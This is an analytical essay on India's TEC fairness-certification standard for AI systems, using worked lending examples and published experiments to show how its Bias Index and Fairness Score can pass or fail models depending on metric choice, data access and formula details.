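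The four-fifths rule and the index limit coincide when 50% of the privileged group and 40% of the unprivileged group have positive labels and the model's error rates are equal for both groups. The ratio of the label rates is then exactly 0.80, which is 0.20 from the ideal. The statistical parity difference is −0.10 and the other three metrics are 0, so the index is √(0.05 / 5) = 0.10. In other cases the two rules can disagree. For example, German Credit's label ratio of 0.88 would pass the four-fifths rule, but its index is over the limit.

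The auditor checks whether each metric falls within the tolerance band, calculates the score, and may then issue a certificate "based on the above observations". The procedure does not specify what should happen when the score passes but one metric is outside its band.

The 2022 paper gives conflicting advice on whether the limits should be the same for everyone. It warns that inflexible limits are impractical because the interpretation of a fairness metric is often subjective, and it allows a narrower band where bias is less tolerable. But it also recommends keeping the band fixed so that results can serve as benchmarks. The final standard seems to allow flexible limits. Agarwal and colleagues describe limits that the assessor sets for the particular use. They say only that a score near 1 indicates minimal bias, and they name no universal pass mark. Two auditors could therefore give two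 systems the same score of 0.88, pass one and fail the other, and both be following the standard.

### The case for one score

The best argument for the score is that most organizations using AI cannot test it themselves. A small company that buys a hiring tool may have neither the staff nor the data to check it for bias. If a neutral body has tested the tool by a known procedure, the buyer can rely on that test. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* compares this to website security, where approved auditors already test sites against an agreed list of common flaws.

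A common scale should also make it harder for developers to choose the metric that makes their system look fairest. If one vendor reports equal TPR and another reports statistical parity, a buyer can't rank them, and each vendor has presumably chosen a test it passes. A fixed formula removes that choice only if its inputs are fixed too, yet the paper claims that the score can compare systems even when auditors have used different metrics for each.

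The paper's own data make that claim hard to accept. Developers may refuse to share their training data, in which case the auditor skips the two label metrics. One test dataset concerns health insurance customers who might buy vehicle insurance. With all five metrics, its Bias Index for sex is 0.112, which is over the limit. With only the three prediction metrics, the index would be 0.009 and the Fairness Score would rise from 0.89 to 0.99. The procedure requires the certificate to mention the omission, but a buyer who compares only the two scores would see a large improvement, even though the only change was that the developer kept its data private.

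The Bias Index is more defensible than the Fairness Score. An auditor reports one Bias Index for each protected attribute alongside the overall score, so a reader can see that the census model did worst on marital status. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the indices to direct repairs to the attribute that needs them, while the Fairness Score is for readers who want a quick overall view.

The procedure also provides for periodic recertification, because a system that keeps learning after its audit can acquire new biases that its certificate may not reflect. The paper does not specify how often.

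Agarwal and two co-authors acknowledge that whoever chooses the protected attributes or the privileged group could manipulate the result, and they leave this problem to future research. Their evidence that the score works is that it generally rose after they rebalanced the training data to remove bias. This is weak support, since making the labels equal across groups automatically sets two of the five metrics to their ideal values.

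### What industry said

The most forceful objections came from BSA, a trade body whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services. In a letter dated 27 January 2023, BSA called parts of the draft "overly prescriptive", including those on metrics and the format of the final report (BSA, 2023). It noted that TEC accepted in the draft that the right metric depends on context, but still prescribed a particular way of scoring and testing. BSA wanted TEC to list the factors that should guide the choice of metric and let companies choose.

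BSA also opposed third-party audits and preferred that companies assess themselves. It argued that there was no agreed standard for auditing AI bias and no professional body to train or discipline AI auditors. It also argued that audit quality would vary with price, and that giving sensitive personal data to audit firms would create a privacy risk.

BSA's members sell the kind of software that auditors would test, so this preference is unsurprising, but the point about auditors was fair in early 2023. Self-assessment would solve the problem but remove the main benefit of a certificate, its independence.

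BSA also made several more modest requests. It asked TEC to limit the standard to high-risk systems, separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that use it, and explain what it meant by the AI "lifecycle". The standard that Agarwal and colleagues describe covers the lifecycle from data collection to deployment, and it keeps the Bias Index and the Fairness Score.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry association, changed its position between the two rounds. In March 2022 Nasscom (2022) told TEC that fairness was not yet clear enough for even a voluntary standard. Some definitions require giving every group the same resources and others require giving each group what it needs, and no Indian government body had officially adopted either. By February 2023 Nasscom (2023) was praising TEC's approach, saying that industry needed uniform metrics.

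It still doubted that one standard could serve every sector, and asked for worked use cases showing which metrics fit where. It suggested testing the draft with the telecom regulator and on government systems such as Digi Yatra, which handles airport passengers, and the income tax department's "faceless" assessments. It also wanted TEC to remove the explanatory notes from the bias-risk questionnaire because they might prejudice the auditor.

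Nasscom's most consequential idea was a label based on the Fairness Score, to tell end users something about systems they cannot inspect. But end users are the people least able to find out which metrics and limits produced the score. A label showing each attribute's Bias Index would be harder to read but more informative.

### Where the standard stands in 2026

The standard mainly covers tabular data, such as loan applications, and supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Agarwal and colleagues propose extending it to images, free text and large language models. For images, they suggest converting visible characteristics into tables so that an auditor can apply ordinary group statistics. For text, one proposed test measures whether a model associates words like "engineer" more closely with "he" than with "she". Another swaps gendered words in a test set and checks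 whether the model's performance changes.

These are established tests, but many don't fit the existing formula. A measure of word association is not a gap between two groups' approval or error rates, and it has a different scale. Before an auditor could average it with a TPR gap, someone would have to decide how much word association is as bad as a TPR gap of 0.10.

For tabular data, auditors can use Nishpaksh, which takes them through the three steps in a web dashboard and produces a report on TEC's certification template. Prakash and colleagues present it as India's first open-source tool that complies with the standard. It includes attributes specific to India and looks for proxies, which are ordinary data fields that reveal a person's group. However, they demonstrated it on the American COMPAS data, which provides little evidence of how the tool handles caste or region.

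Nishpaksh also changes what the Bias Index means. In the 2022 formula, M′_j is a metric's ideal value. In Nishpaksh, it is the metric's value for a baseline model trained with a fairness constraint, so the index measures how far a system is from that model. A system that matched the baseline on every metric would have an index of 0 and a Fairness Score of 1, even if both were unfair. The baseline in the demonstration was trained with a statistical parity constraint, so the score still depends on a choice among fairness criteria, which the averaging was supposed to avoid. The tool also calculates statistical parity and disparate impact from predictions, whereas the 2022 procedure uses training labels. An auditor using the tool and one following the 2022 procedure could therefore report Fairness Scores for the same system that measure different quantities.

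The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) could give the standard more force, since it has power over companies that TEC can only advise. On 30 October 2026 it released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecom networks and services, and asked for comments by 27 November. Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) explains that telecom companies would need AI policies approved by their boards, human oversight of every AI system, and a process for reporting serious incidents to the regulator. They would also sort their systems into high, medium and low risk. TRAI lists bias acquired during training or use among the dangers.

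The draft's stated basis is the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the central government released in February 2026 and which include fairness and equity among their seven principles. IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026) does not mention TEC 57050 or any fairness score, and it is unclear whether telecom companies will ever need a TEC rating. They may still want one, because the draft would make them responsible for the results of AI systems they buy as well as those they build, which gives them a reason to ask suppliers for evidence of fairness.

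## What happens to the score when groups have different base rates?

The lender from the earlier examples has 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom 500 in group A and 300 in group B would repay. It has to choose between two classifiers that differ only in how they treat group B. Classifier P gives group B the same PPV and TPR as group A, and classifier E gives it the same TPR and FPR. Because the base rates differ, no imperfect classifier can make all three metrics equal across the groups.

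The procedure in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (2022) reduces each classifier to one number. The calculations below generously assume that the training records show the same base rates as the applicants and that the auditor knows which refused applicants would have repaid. Group A is the privileged group. The calculations use the paper's suggested limits, a Bias Index of at most 0.1 and a Fairness Score of at least 0.9, although the final standard lets the assessor set the limits.

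### A perfect predictor fails

| Metric | Ideal | Perfect predictor | Classifier E | Classifier P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (labels) | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Disparate impact ratio (labels) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Equal opportunity difference (TPR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference (FPR) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.171 |
| Average odds difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.086 |
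| Sum of squared distances | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.237 |
| Bias Index | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| Fairness Score | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The perfect predictor differs from the ideal only in the first two rows. Its label difference is 0.20 from the ideal (0.20² = 0.04) and its label ratio is 0.40 from the ideal (0.40² = 0.16), so the squared distances add up to 0.20. Dividing by the five metrics gives 0.04, the square root of that is 0.20, and the score is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Classifier E also has no gap in error rates, so its calculation is the same. For Classifier P, the sum also includes the squares of its FPR gap (0.171² = 0.029) and its average odds difference, which is half that gap (0.086² = 0.007).

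A lender that never made a mistake would get the same failing score as a lender whose loans to group B go bad half the time. The lender without mistakes fails because two of the five metrics describe the training records, which no model can change. The impossibility theorems don't cause this failure, because a perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, PPV equality and calibration together.

If group A's base rate is 50%, no model can pass once group B's is below 40%. When group B's base rate is lower by g, the label difference is g from its ideal and the label ratio is 2g from its own. The squares add up to g² + 4g² = 5g², and dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives g. The label metrics alone therefore produce a Bias Index equal to the base-rate gap, and the prediction metrics can only add to it.

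The limit is tighter when the outcome is rare, because a small difference can then be a large ratio. If 10% of group A has the outcome, group B's base rate must be at least 7.8% to stay within the limit. In the paper's health insurance data, about 13.8% of men and 10.4% of women have a positive label, and that gap of 3.4 percentage points alone produces an index of 0.112. The paper's discussion reports no significant gender bias in this dataset, although the index exceeds the paper's limit.

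These results follow from the published set of metrics, and an auditor may choose others. Auditors also have reason to check the labels, since a gap between groups in the records may come from past discrimination. But that is a finding about the records, and including it in a model's certified score will lower the score for good and bad models alike.

Suppose an auditor computes the first two metrics from the system's decisions, as Nishpaksh does, but keeps the ideal values at 0 and 1. The perfect predictor approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so its score is still 0.80. Classifier E approves 42% of group B, which brings its difference to −0.08, its ratio to 0.84 and its score to 0.92. Classifier E now passes and the perfect predictor fails. The only reason is that E approves 210 people in group B who will default.

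Resampling the training records, as the 2022 experiments did, also raises the score whether or not applicants benefit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures. But data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable candidates, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

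### Without the training data, the verdict changes

If the developer withholds the training data, the auditor skips the two label metrics and uses the remaining three. Classifier E has no gap on any of them, so its index is 0 and its Fairness Score is 1.00. Yet 70% of the people it approves in group A repay, compared with 50% in group B. Classifier P, whose approvals are equally reliable in both groups, has squared distances of 0.029 and 0.007. Their sum divided by 3 is 0.012, which gives an index of 0.111 and a failing score of 0.89.

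An auditor could just as easily reach the opposite verdict by replacing the average odds difference, which only repeats the TPR and FPR gaps, with the difference in PPV, as the procedure allows. Classifier E then has one gap of 0.20, an index of 0.115 and a score of 0.88, so it fails. Classifier P has one gap of 0.171, an index of 0.099 and a score of 0.90, so it narrowly passes.

| Metrics in the score | Perfect predictor | Classifier E | Classifier P |
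|---|---|---|---|
| All five, as published | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All five, with the first two taken from decisions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| The three prediction metrics | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| The same three, with PPV difference in place of average odds | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Whoever chose the published metrics in effect chose equal error rates over equal PPV, but a buyer can't tell from the score that anyone made that choice. On ProPublica's figures for black and white defendants, the three prediction metrics give COMPAS a score of 0.79. A score based only on the PPV difference, which is closer to Northpointe's defence, would be 0.96.

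The three-metric version doesn't measure accuracy either. A lender that approved 40% of each group at random would have equal TPRs and FPRs across groups and score 1.00.

The three-metric version of the procedure has a condition that the test data should be "close to unbiased" for every protected attribute. If that means equal shares of positive labels across groups, it makes matters worse, because even an auditor who checked PPV would miss the problem. Suppose the auditor builds a test set in which half of group B would repay. Classifier E still approves 70% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, so its PPV for group B in the test is 0.70, the same as for group A. Among the lender's real applicants, its PPV for group B is 0.50.

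### Is approximate equality enough?

One could reply that exact equality is unnecessary. Classifier C, for example, is a compromise that treats group A as before and approves 350 people in group B, 210 of whom repay.

| | Group A | Group B, classifier C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| PPV | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Every gap is within the paper's tolerance band of plus or minus 0.10, so the conflict disappears for a certificate that requires nothing stricter. Classifier C's score from the three prediction metrics is 0.94. At the lender's usual profit and loss per loan, it loses $35,000 in group B, less than half of classifier E's loss there.

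A gap of 0.10 may not be small. Applicants who would default are one and a half times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B. The ratio of the two FPRs is 0.67, well below the 0.80 minimum that the four-fifths rule sets for selection rates.

Classifier C is also at the very edge of what is possible. If group B's TPR stays at 0.70, lowering its FPR to improve PPV pushes the FPR gap over 0.10, and raising the FPR pushes PPV below 0.60. When group B's base rate is lower, there is no longer any setting that works:

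| Group B's base rate | PPV in group B if its FPR is 0.20 | FPR in group B if its PPV is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

To stay within 0.10 of group A, group B needs an FPR of at least 0.20 and a PPV of at least 0.60. If group B's base rate is 0.20, the lender must miss one of these targets by a wide margin. Letting group B's TPR rise to 0.80 helps only a little, lowering the minimum workable base rate from 0.30 to about 0.27. The three-metric Fairness Score for the middle column is 0.94 in every row, even though group B's PPV falls from 0.70 to 0.28.

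Better prediction helps. If the lender had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 in group A, its PPV there would be 0.90. If group B had a base rate of only 0.20, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 would give a PPV of 0.82, and every gap would again be within 0.10.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a method that auditors can use to find such settings automatically. It takes tolerances for several criteria at once and adjusts a trained model's decisions to meet them. If no adjustment can meet them, it calculates the smallest uniform loosening of the tolerances that would make one possible. For this lender, with group A's rates and group B's TPR fixed, tolerances of 0.05 would have to double to 0.10. If the certificate included this figure, a buyer could see how hard the base rates made the task.

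### How often near-fair models exist

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that the impossibility theorem is much less of an obstacle in practice than researchers had assumed, because practitioners are usually content with approximate equality. They begin with a formula for the share of all possible pairs of FPR and false-negative rate at which two groups can have nearly equal FPR, false-negative rate and accuracy. For a tolerance γ and a base-rate gap g, it is

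4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

At a tolerance of 0.05 and the lender's gap of 0.20, the share is 75%. At a gap of 0.40 it is 44%.

The formula concerns accuracy, which is easier to equalize than PPV. Classifier E meets it exactly, with 70% accuracy in both groups, and still has a PPV gap of 0.20. For PPV, Bell and colleagues found no simple formula, so they counted solutions on a grid of rates in steps of 0.01. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 when they required exact equality to 199,314 at a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, solutions were plentiful as long as the base rates differed by less than 0.20. They were densest when both base rates were near 50%, so a pair like 40% and 50% had more solutions than 10% and 20%.

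They then tested five real datasets, covering exams in Ukraine, Portuguese school students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and the US census. For each dataset and a range of selection sizes, they checked whether some selection of people would keep FPR, false-negative rate and PPV in every group within 20% of a reference group's, without lowering overall PPV, which they capped at 70%. Only three of the 32 combinations of outcome and protected attribute had no solution at any size.

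| Outcome and grouping | Range of base rates | Largest gap (points) | Share selected for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, by race | 42–50% | 8 | Any |
| US travel time, by race | 49–69% | 21 | 5–55% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 45–90% | 45 | 5–10% |
| Loan default, by sex | 21–24% | 3 | Any |
| Loan default, by education | 11–25% | 15 | None |
| German exam, rural or urban | 9–27% | 18 | None |
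| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4–11% | 6 | None |

The size of the gap in base rates isn't the only factor. No selection worked with a gap of 6 points when the outcome was rare, but many worked with a gap of 21 points when the base rates were around 50% to 70%. Raising the cap on PPV to 85% made a solution possible for the German exam but not for loans by education. Selecting fewer people also tends to help, because a calibrated model has a higher PPV when it picks only its safest cases.

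These results show less than the headline suggests. The search program was given everyone's recorded outcome and looked for a set of people that met the conditions. Bell and colleagues correctly reason that if such a set exists, so does a model that selects it, since a function could look up each person's row number. But a lender needs a model that works on new applicants, whose outcomes it doesn't know, and they leave open how to find one. So near-fairness on all three rates is usually mathematically possible, but the search doesn't establish how often a trained model can achieve it.

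Later work hasn't settled the question. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* evaluates adjustments to trained models in eight domains and reports gaps in both selection rates and error rates for each, because a single metric can hide the trade-off. It does not report PPV, the rate on which Bell and colleagues' result depends, for every domain.

### One threshold for each group

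The simplest technical way around a difference in base rates is to give each group its own decision threshold. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulate 20,000 people with calibrated scores, split into two equal groups with the lender's base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
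|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False-negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| PPV | 73.1% | 68.5% | 53.9% |

Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 while keeping group A's at 0.50 nearly equalizes the error rates, but it produces a 19-point PPV gap and reduces overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. The three-metric Fairness Score rises from 0.79 to 0.99.

For a lender, this means approving someone in group B with a 35% chance of repaying and refusing someone in group A with a 45% chance. The refused applicant could reasonably ask why, and lenders cannot do this where the law forbids them to consider group membership.

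Separate thresholds alone will not usually equalize both error rates exactly. The lender may also have to randomize, for example by randomly assigning applicants to a stricter or looser threshold. Smola and Smola calculated the best rules that equalize both rates on three datasets, using TPR minus FPR to measure how informative a group's decisions are. Exact equality did not reduce this measure for the harder-to-predict group in any of the 30 combinations of dataset and random split. The entire loss fell on the easier-to-predict group, whose decisions had to become as uninformative as the other group's.

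### Keeping calibration and one error rate

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that if scores must stay calibrated, a developer can still equalize one error measure across groups. It can be the average score among people without the outcome, the average score among people with it, or a single weighted mix of the two. Equalizing a second measure as well brings the impossibility back.

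The method works by withholding information. Suppose the lender's scores are calibrated, and applicants who would not repay have an average score of 0.20 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The lender can raise group B's average to 0.20 by picking a third of the group at random and replacing their scores with 0.30, the group's base rate. The new average is two thirds of 0.15 plus one third of 0.30, which is 0.20. The scores remain calibrated because 30% of the randomly chosen people do repay.

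This lowers the average score of repayers in group B from 0.65 to 0.53. A lender that approves only scores above 0.70 would refuse everyone in the random third, including people it would otherwise have approved. Nobody in group A benefits. Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the original scores were the best available, no calibrated method can meet the condition with fewer errors. They concede that people will find it hard to accept important decisions made at random.

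Sometimes even this is impossible. Replacing every score in group B with 0.30 would raise its non-repayers' average only to 0.30, so if group A's non-repayers averaged 0.40, the lender could not match them. Pleiss and colleagues found this problem with COMPAS. To match the average score of black defendants who did not reoffend, the scores for white defendants would have had to be less informative than giving them all the same number. The researchers recommend improving prediction for black defendants by collecting more data or better features.

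The other two experiments went better. On US income data, equalizing the average scores of high-earning men and women was feasible but widened the gap between the men and women who were not high earners. On heart disease data, with a missed case counted as three times as bad as a false alarm, middle-aged and older adults were already nearly equal, and the adjustment did little harm.

Pleiss and colleagues' pessimism is compatible with Bell and colleagues' optimism because they set different conditions. Pleiss and colleagues require exact equality and calibration at every value of a score, and they assume that the developer can't build a better model. Bell and colleagues require only that PPV be similar, accept gaps of up to 20%, and don't ask whether anyone can train the model.

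### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

The last route requires the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to satisfy equalized odds. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for this to be possible, the share of approved people who have the outcome must be at least the decision threshold in every group, and the share of refused people who have it must be below the threshold.

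Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.50, which would make sense if a default cost as much as a repaid loan earned. Classifier E meets the condition. The lender could give approved applicants a score of 0.70 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and refused applicants 0.30 in group A and 0.155 in group B. Each score equals the share of people with that score who repay, so the scores are calibrated. Applying the 0.50 threshold to these scores gives classifier E's decisions, with equal TPRs and FPRs.

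This approach fails at the lender's actual break-even threshold of 0.70, because only half of the people classifier E approves in group B repay. To satisfy both criteria, the TPR would have to be at least 5.4 times the FPR in both groups, but classifier E's TPR is only 2.3 times its FPR. The lender would need a better model or would have to approve far fewer people.

Where the method works, the score is tailored to one threshold. If the lender moves the threshold because its costs change, the error rates may no longer match. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar can match the error rates across a range of thresholds, but this leaves fewer workable solutions and makes the scores less accurate.

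On the COMPAS data, it is possible to remove the gap in error rates between black and white defendants at ProPublica's cutoff while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had failed to do this because they tried to equalize average scores, rather than only the decisions at one cutoff.

They also tried a milder version on lending, using a US household survey to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The scores had to be calibrated and the TPR had to be equal for more and less educated applicants, but the FPR could differ. The last column below adds the three-metric Fairness Score for each model.

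| Model | Lender's loss | TPR, more / less educated | FPR, more / less educated | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all data | 0.517 | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 | 0.89 |
| Calibrated with equal TPR | 0.532 | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 | 0.97 |
| Most accurate, sensitive data left out | 0.591 | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 | 0.95 |

Equalizing the true positive rate across groups raised the lender's loss by about 3%, which seems modest. Creditworthy applicants with less education gained, while those with more education lost.

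The third model follows the common practice of ignoring sensitive information. It is the worst of the three for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups, yet it passes with a score of 0.95. The most accurate model fails with 0.89, even though it approves more creditworthy people in both groups.

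## Can averaging several metrics hide a failure?

It can, and the paper that proposed the score contains an example. In *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, a model trained on the German Credit data had a Fairness Score of 0.8963, just below the suggested pass mark of 0.9. Agarwal and two co-authors then resampled the records so that men and women had the same share of good-risk labels, and trained a new model. It passed with a score of 0.9136, but the gaps between men's and women's error rates had grown.

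| Metric | Original data | Rebalanced by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (labels) | −0.0854 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio (labels) | 0.8816 | 1 |
| TPR, men minus women | 0.0679 | −0.0890 |
| FPR, men minus women | 0.1333 | 0.1670 |
| Average odds difference | −0.1006 | −0.0390 |
| Bias Index | 0.1037 | 0.0864 |
| Fairness Score | 0.8963 | 0.9136 |

The test set was small, so chance may explain part of the change. On these figures, though, the verdict moved the wrong way.

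Resampling set the two label metrics to their ideal values, regardless of the new model's predictions. That cut the sum of squared distances by 0.021, while the increases in the TPR and FPR gaps added only 0.013.

The average odds difference also shrank, because its two parts began to cancel. The original model approved men more often than women among both good and bad risks. The rebalanced model approves men less often than women among good risks and more often among bad ones. Because the gaps now have opposite signs, the size of their average fell from 0.101 to 0.039 even though each gap grew. *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning* (2022) also uses an absolute average odds difference, which averages the sizes of the gaps so that they cannot cancel. With that version, the rebalanced model's value would be 0.128 and its score 0.898, which fails.

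None of the five metrics shows how much worse the new model is at separating good risks from bad among men than among women. TPR minus FPR, which measures this ability, was 0.065 lower for men in the original model and is 0.256 lower in the new one. The paper nevertheless concludes that the sex bias "gets addressed" by rebalancing.

The paper's census experiments show the same pattern for race, where rebalancing cut the Bias Index from 0.186 to 0.049 while the TPR gap grew from 0.005 to 0.099. Rebalancing by marital status, however, brought a real improvement. It reduced the TPR gap between married and unmarried people from 0.412 to 0.001 and halved the FPR gap, and the score rose from 0.65 to 0.89. Someone who sees only the scores can't distinguish this improvement from the misleading one for race.

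### The same result from a different method

Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026), in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, use the score to judge a new classifier. They leave out the average odds difference and calculate statistical parity and the disparate impact ratio from the model's predictions. Their method sets a separate decision threshold for each group so that the group's share of positive predictions matches the overall share. By design, this pushes those two metrics towards their ideal values.

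| Dataset and attribute | Model | TPR gap | FPR gap | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, sex | Standard | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.776 |
| | New | 0.217 | 0.148 | 0.909 |
| COMPAS, race | Standard | 0.216 | 0.187 | 0.556 |
| | New | 0.226 | 0.268 | 0.812 |
| Heart disease, sex | Standard | 0.095 | 0.074 | 0.919 |
| | New | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.979 |

On the heart disease data, every gap shrank, so the higher score is deserved. On the census data, the TPR gap grew almost sevenfold, yet the model went from failing to passing. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%, and men and women now get positive predictions equally often, so the new model isn't simply worse. But it passes because it gave up more equal TPRs for equal rates of positive predictions.

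The new census model also passes because of a calculation error. Arthur and colleagues print the root-mean-square formula, but their reported indexes match a plain average of the absolute gaps. With the printed formula, the model scores 0.869, which is a fail.

### Weights that nobody chose

An equal-weighted average looks neutral, but it contains weights. The formula shows what they are. Let t and f be the gaps in TPR and FPR, g the gap in positive labels, and p the privileged group's share of positive labels. The five squared distances then add up to

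g² × (1 + 1/p²) + 1.25t² + 1.25f² + 0.5tf

When half of the privileged group has a positive label, the squared label gap has a weight of 5, four times the weight of either error-rate gap. When only 10% of the group has a positive label, the weight is 101, about eighty times that of either error-rate gap. Agarwal and the two co-authors don't argue for these weights, which result from counting the label gap once as a difference and again as a ratio.

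The cancellation comes from the last term. Suppose two models have no label gap, and both have TPR and FPR gaps of 0.14. The model whose gaps favour the same group scores 0.892 and fails, while the one whose gaps favour different groups scores 0.911 and passes. One could defend this by arguing that leniency towards one group throughout is worse than uneven accuracy, but the paper doesn't make that argument, which is about values.

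The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers these problems for indexes that rank countries on subjects such as competitiveness or technology. It notes that equal weights are still weights, and that combining closely related indicators can count the same thing twice. It doesn't recommend dropping every overlapping indicator, because two related measures may capture different things. For example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in one index, but both might still be worth including. That reasoning doesn't apply to the average odds difference, because an auditor who knows the TPR and FPR gaps can calculate it exactly.

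The weights could at least be explicit. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) defines a "contextual fairness" measure that combines several measures, each with a stated weight. Stating the weights doesn't show that they are right, but it lets critics dispute them.

### Adding attributes can turn a fail into a pass

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool for caste alone and finds a Bias Index of 0.15. The Fairness Score is 0.85, so the tool fails. The auditor then tests two more attributes and finds an index of 0 for both. The root mean square of the three indices is √(0.15² / 3) = 0.087, so the score rises to 0.913 and the tool passes, even though it treats applicants of different castes exactly as before.

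In general, if one attribute has index b and the other attributes are perfect, the score for m attributes is

FS = 1 − b / √m

An index of 0.20 therefore passes when combined with three perfect attributes. Even the census model's index of 0.49 for marital status would pass with 24 of them. A developer could look for attributes that have nothing to do with the decision, such as whether a person was born in an odd or even month, and each one would improve the score.

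The same dilution happens within an attribute. If a system's only fault is an FPR gap, the five-metric index is half that gap, so an FPR gap of 0.20 just passes. The OECD calls this compensability, meaning a surplus on one component can make up for a deficit on another. Squaring the gaps limits compensability by giving large gaps more weight than a plain average would, but does not remove it. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) explain that power means, the family of averages that includes the root mean square, still let components substitute for one another.

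Whether that is acceptable depends on what the components represent. The handbook recommends methods without compensation when the goals are equally legitimate and a gain on one should not make up for a loss on another, as with economic growth and environmental damage. Fair treatment by sex and fair treatment by caste seem to be such goals, because a tool's equal treatment of men and women does not help a woman who is refused a job because of her caste.

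A simple score that doesn't let good results on one metric offset bad results on another would report the largest distance from the ideal. For German Credit, that distance rises from 0.133 to 0.167 after rebalancing, so the score at least moves in the right direction.

### Which group goes on top?

*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* calculates the disparate impact ratio by dividing the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, while Nishpaksh uses the inverse. The ideal value is 1 either way, but the same disparity gives a different distance from it. A ratio of 0.80 is 0.20 from the ideal, while its inverse, 1.25, is 0.25 away.

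Inverting the ratio changes the score little when the groups are similar and a lot when they are not. It lowers the original German Credit score from 0.896 to 0.892 and the health insurance score from 0.888 to 0.851. In the census data, unmarried people are about one seventh as likely as married people to have a positive label, so the ratio is 0.86 from the ideal of 1 in one direction and 6.0 from it in the other. Inverting the ratios for all three census attributes lowers the Fairness Score from 0.65 to −0.64, with no change to the data or the model.

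Using the logarithm of the ratio would solve the problem, because a ratio and its inverse have logarithms of the same size. Always putting the smaller rate on top would also solve it.

### A "fair" baseline with larger gaps

Nishpaksh measures distance from a baseline model rather than from the ideal values, which causes a problem in its own demonstration. On COMPAS data, Prakash and colleagues compared the baseline with a "racial bias" model and a "gender bias" model, which used race-related and gender-related features without any fairness constraint.

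| Metric (ideal value 0) | Baseline ("fair") | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Disparate impact ratio minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| TPR gap | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

The baseline is further from the ideal than the racial bias model on every metric, including statistical parity, which its training was supposed to enforce. Yet Prakash and colleagues describe the baseline as the closest to parity. Swapped column headings would explain the contradiction, but then the "fair" model would still have a statistical parity gap of 0.106.

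If the headings are right, the index makes the wrong model look fairer. Measured from the ideal values, the Bias Index would be 0.38 for the baseline and 0.18 for the racial bias model. The tool's formula measures from the baseline instead, which gives the baseline an index of 0 and the racial bias model an index of 0.20. Under that formula, a model with no gaps would have an index of 0.38 and a score of 0.62, because it would differ so much from the baseline.

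The last row of the table also contradicts the definition of equalized odds. Prakash and colleagues define it as the size of the TPR gap plus the size of the FPR gap, so it can't be smaller than the TPR gap, but it is in all three columns. The printed values equal the size of the average odds difference, which is half the signed sum of the two gaps. Working back from the average odds difference gives FPR gaps of 0.126, 0.054 and −0.178, so the equalized odds values should be 0.352, 0.148 and 0.546, double the printed ones.

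It isn't clear whether the error is in the table or in the software. If it is in the software, an auditor who selects both metrics will count the same quantity twice. For a model like the rebalanced German Credit one, opposite gaps would also cancel in a metric designed to prevent that. The formulas are also ambiguous, since Prakash and colleagues calculate one Bias Index per model but then average the indexes over protected attributes.

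### How much depends on design choices?

The OECD handbook recommends testing the sensitivity of any composite indicator by recalculating it with other reasonable weights, components and averaging methods, then checking whether the ranking holds. German Credit is a convenient example because there are only two models to rank.

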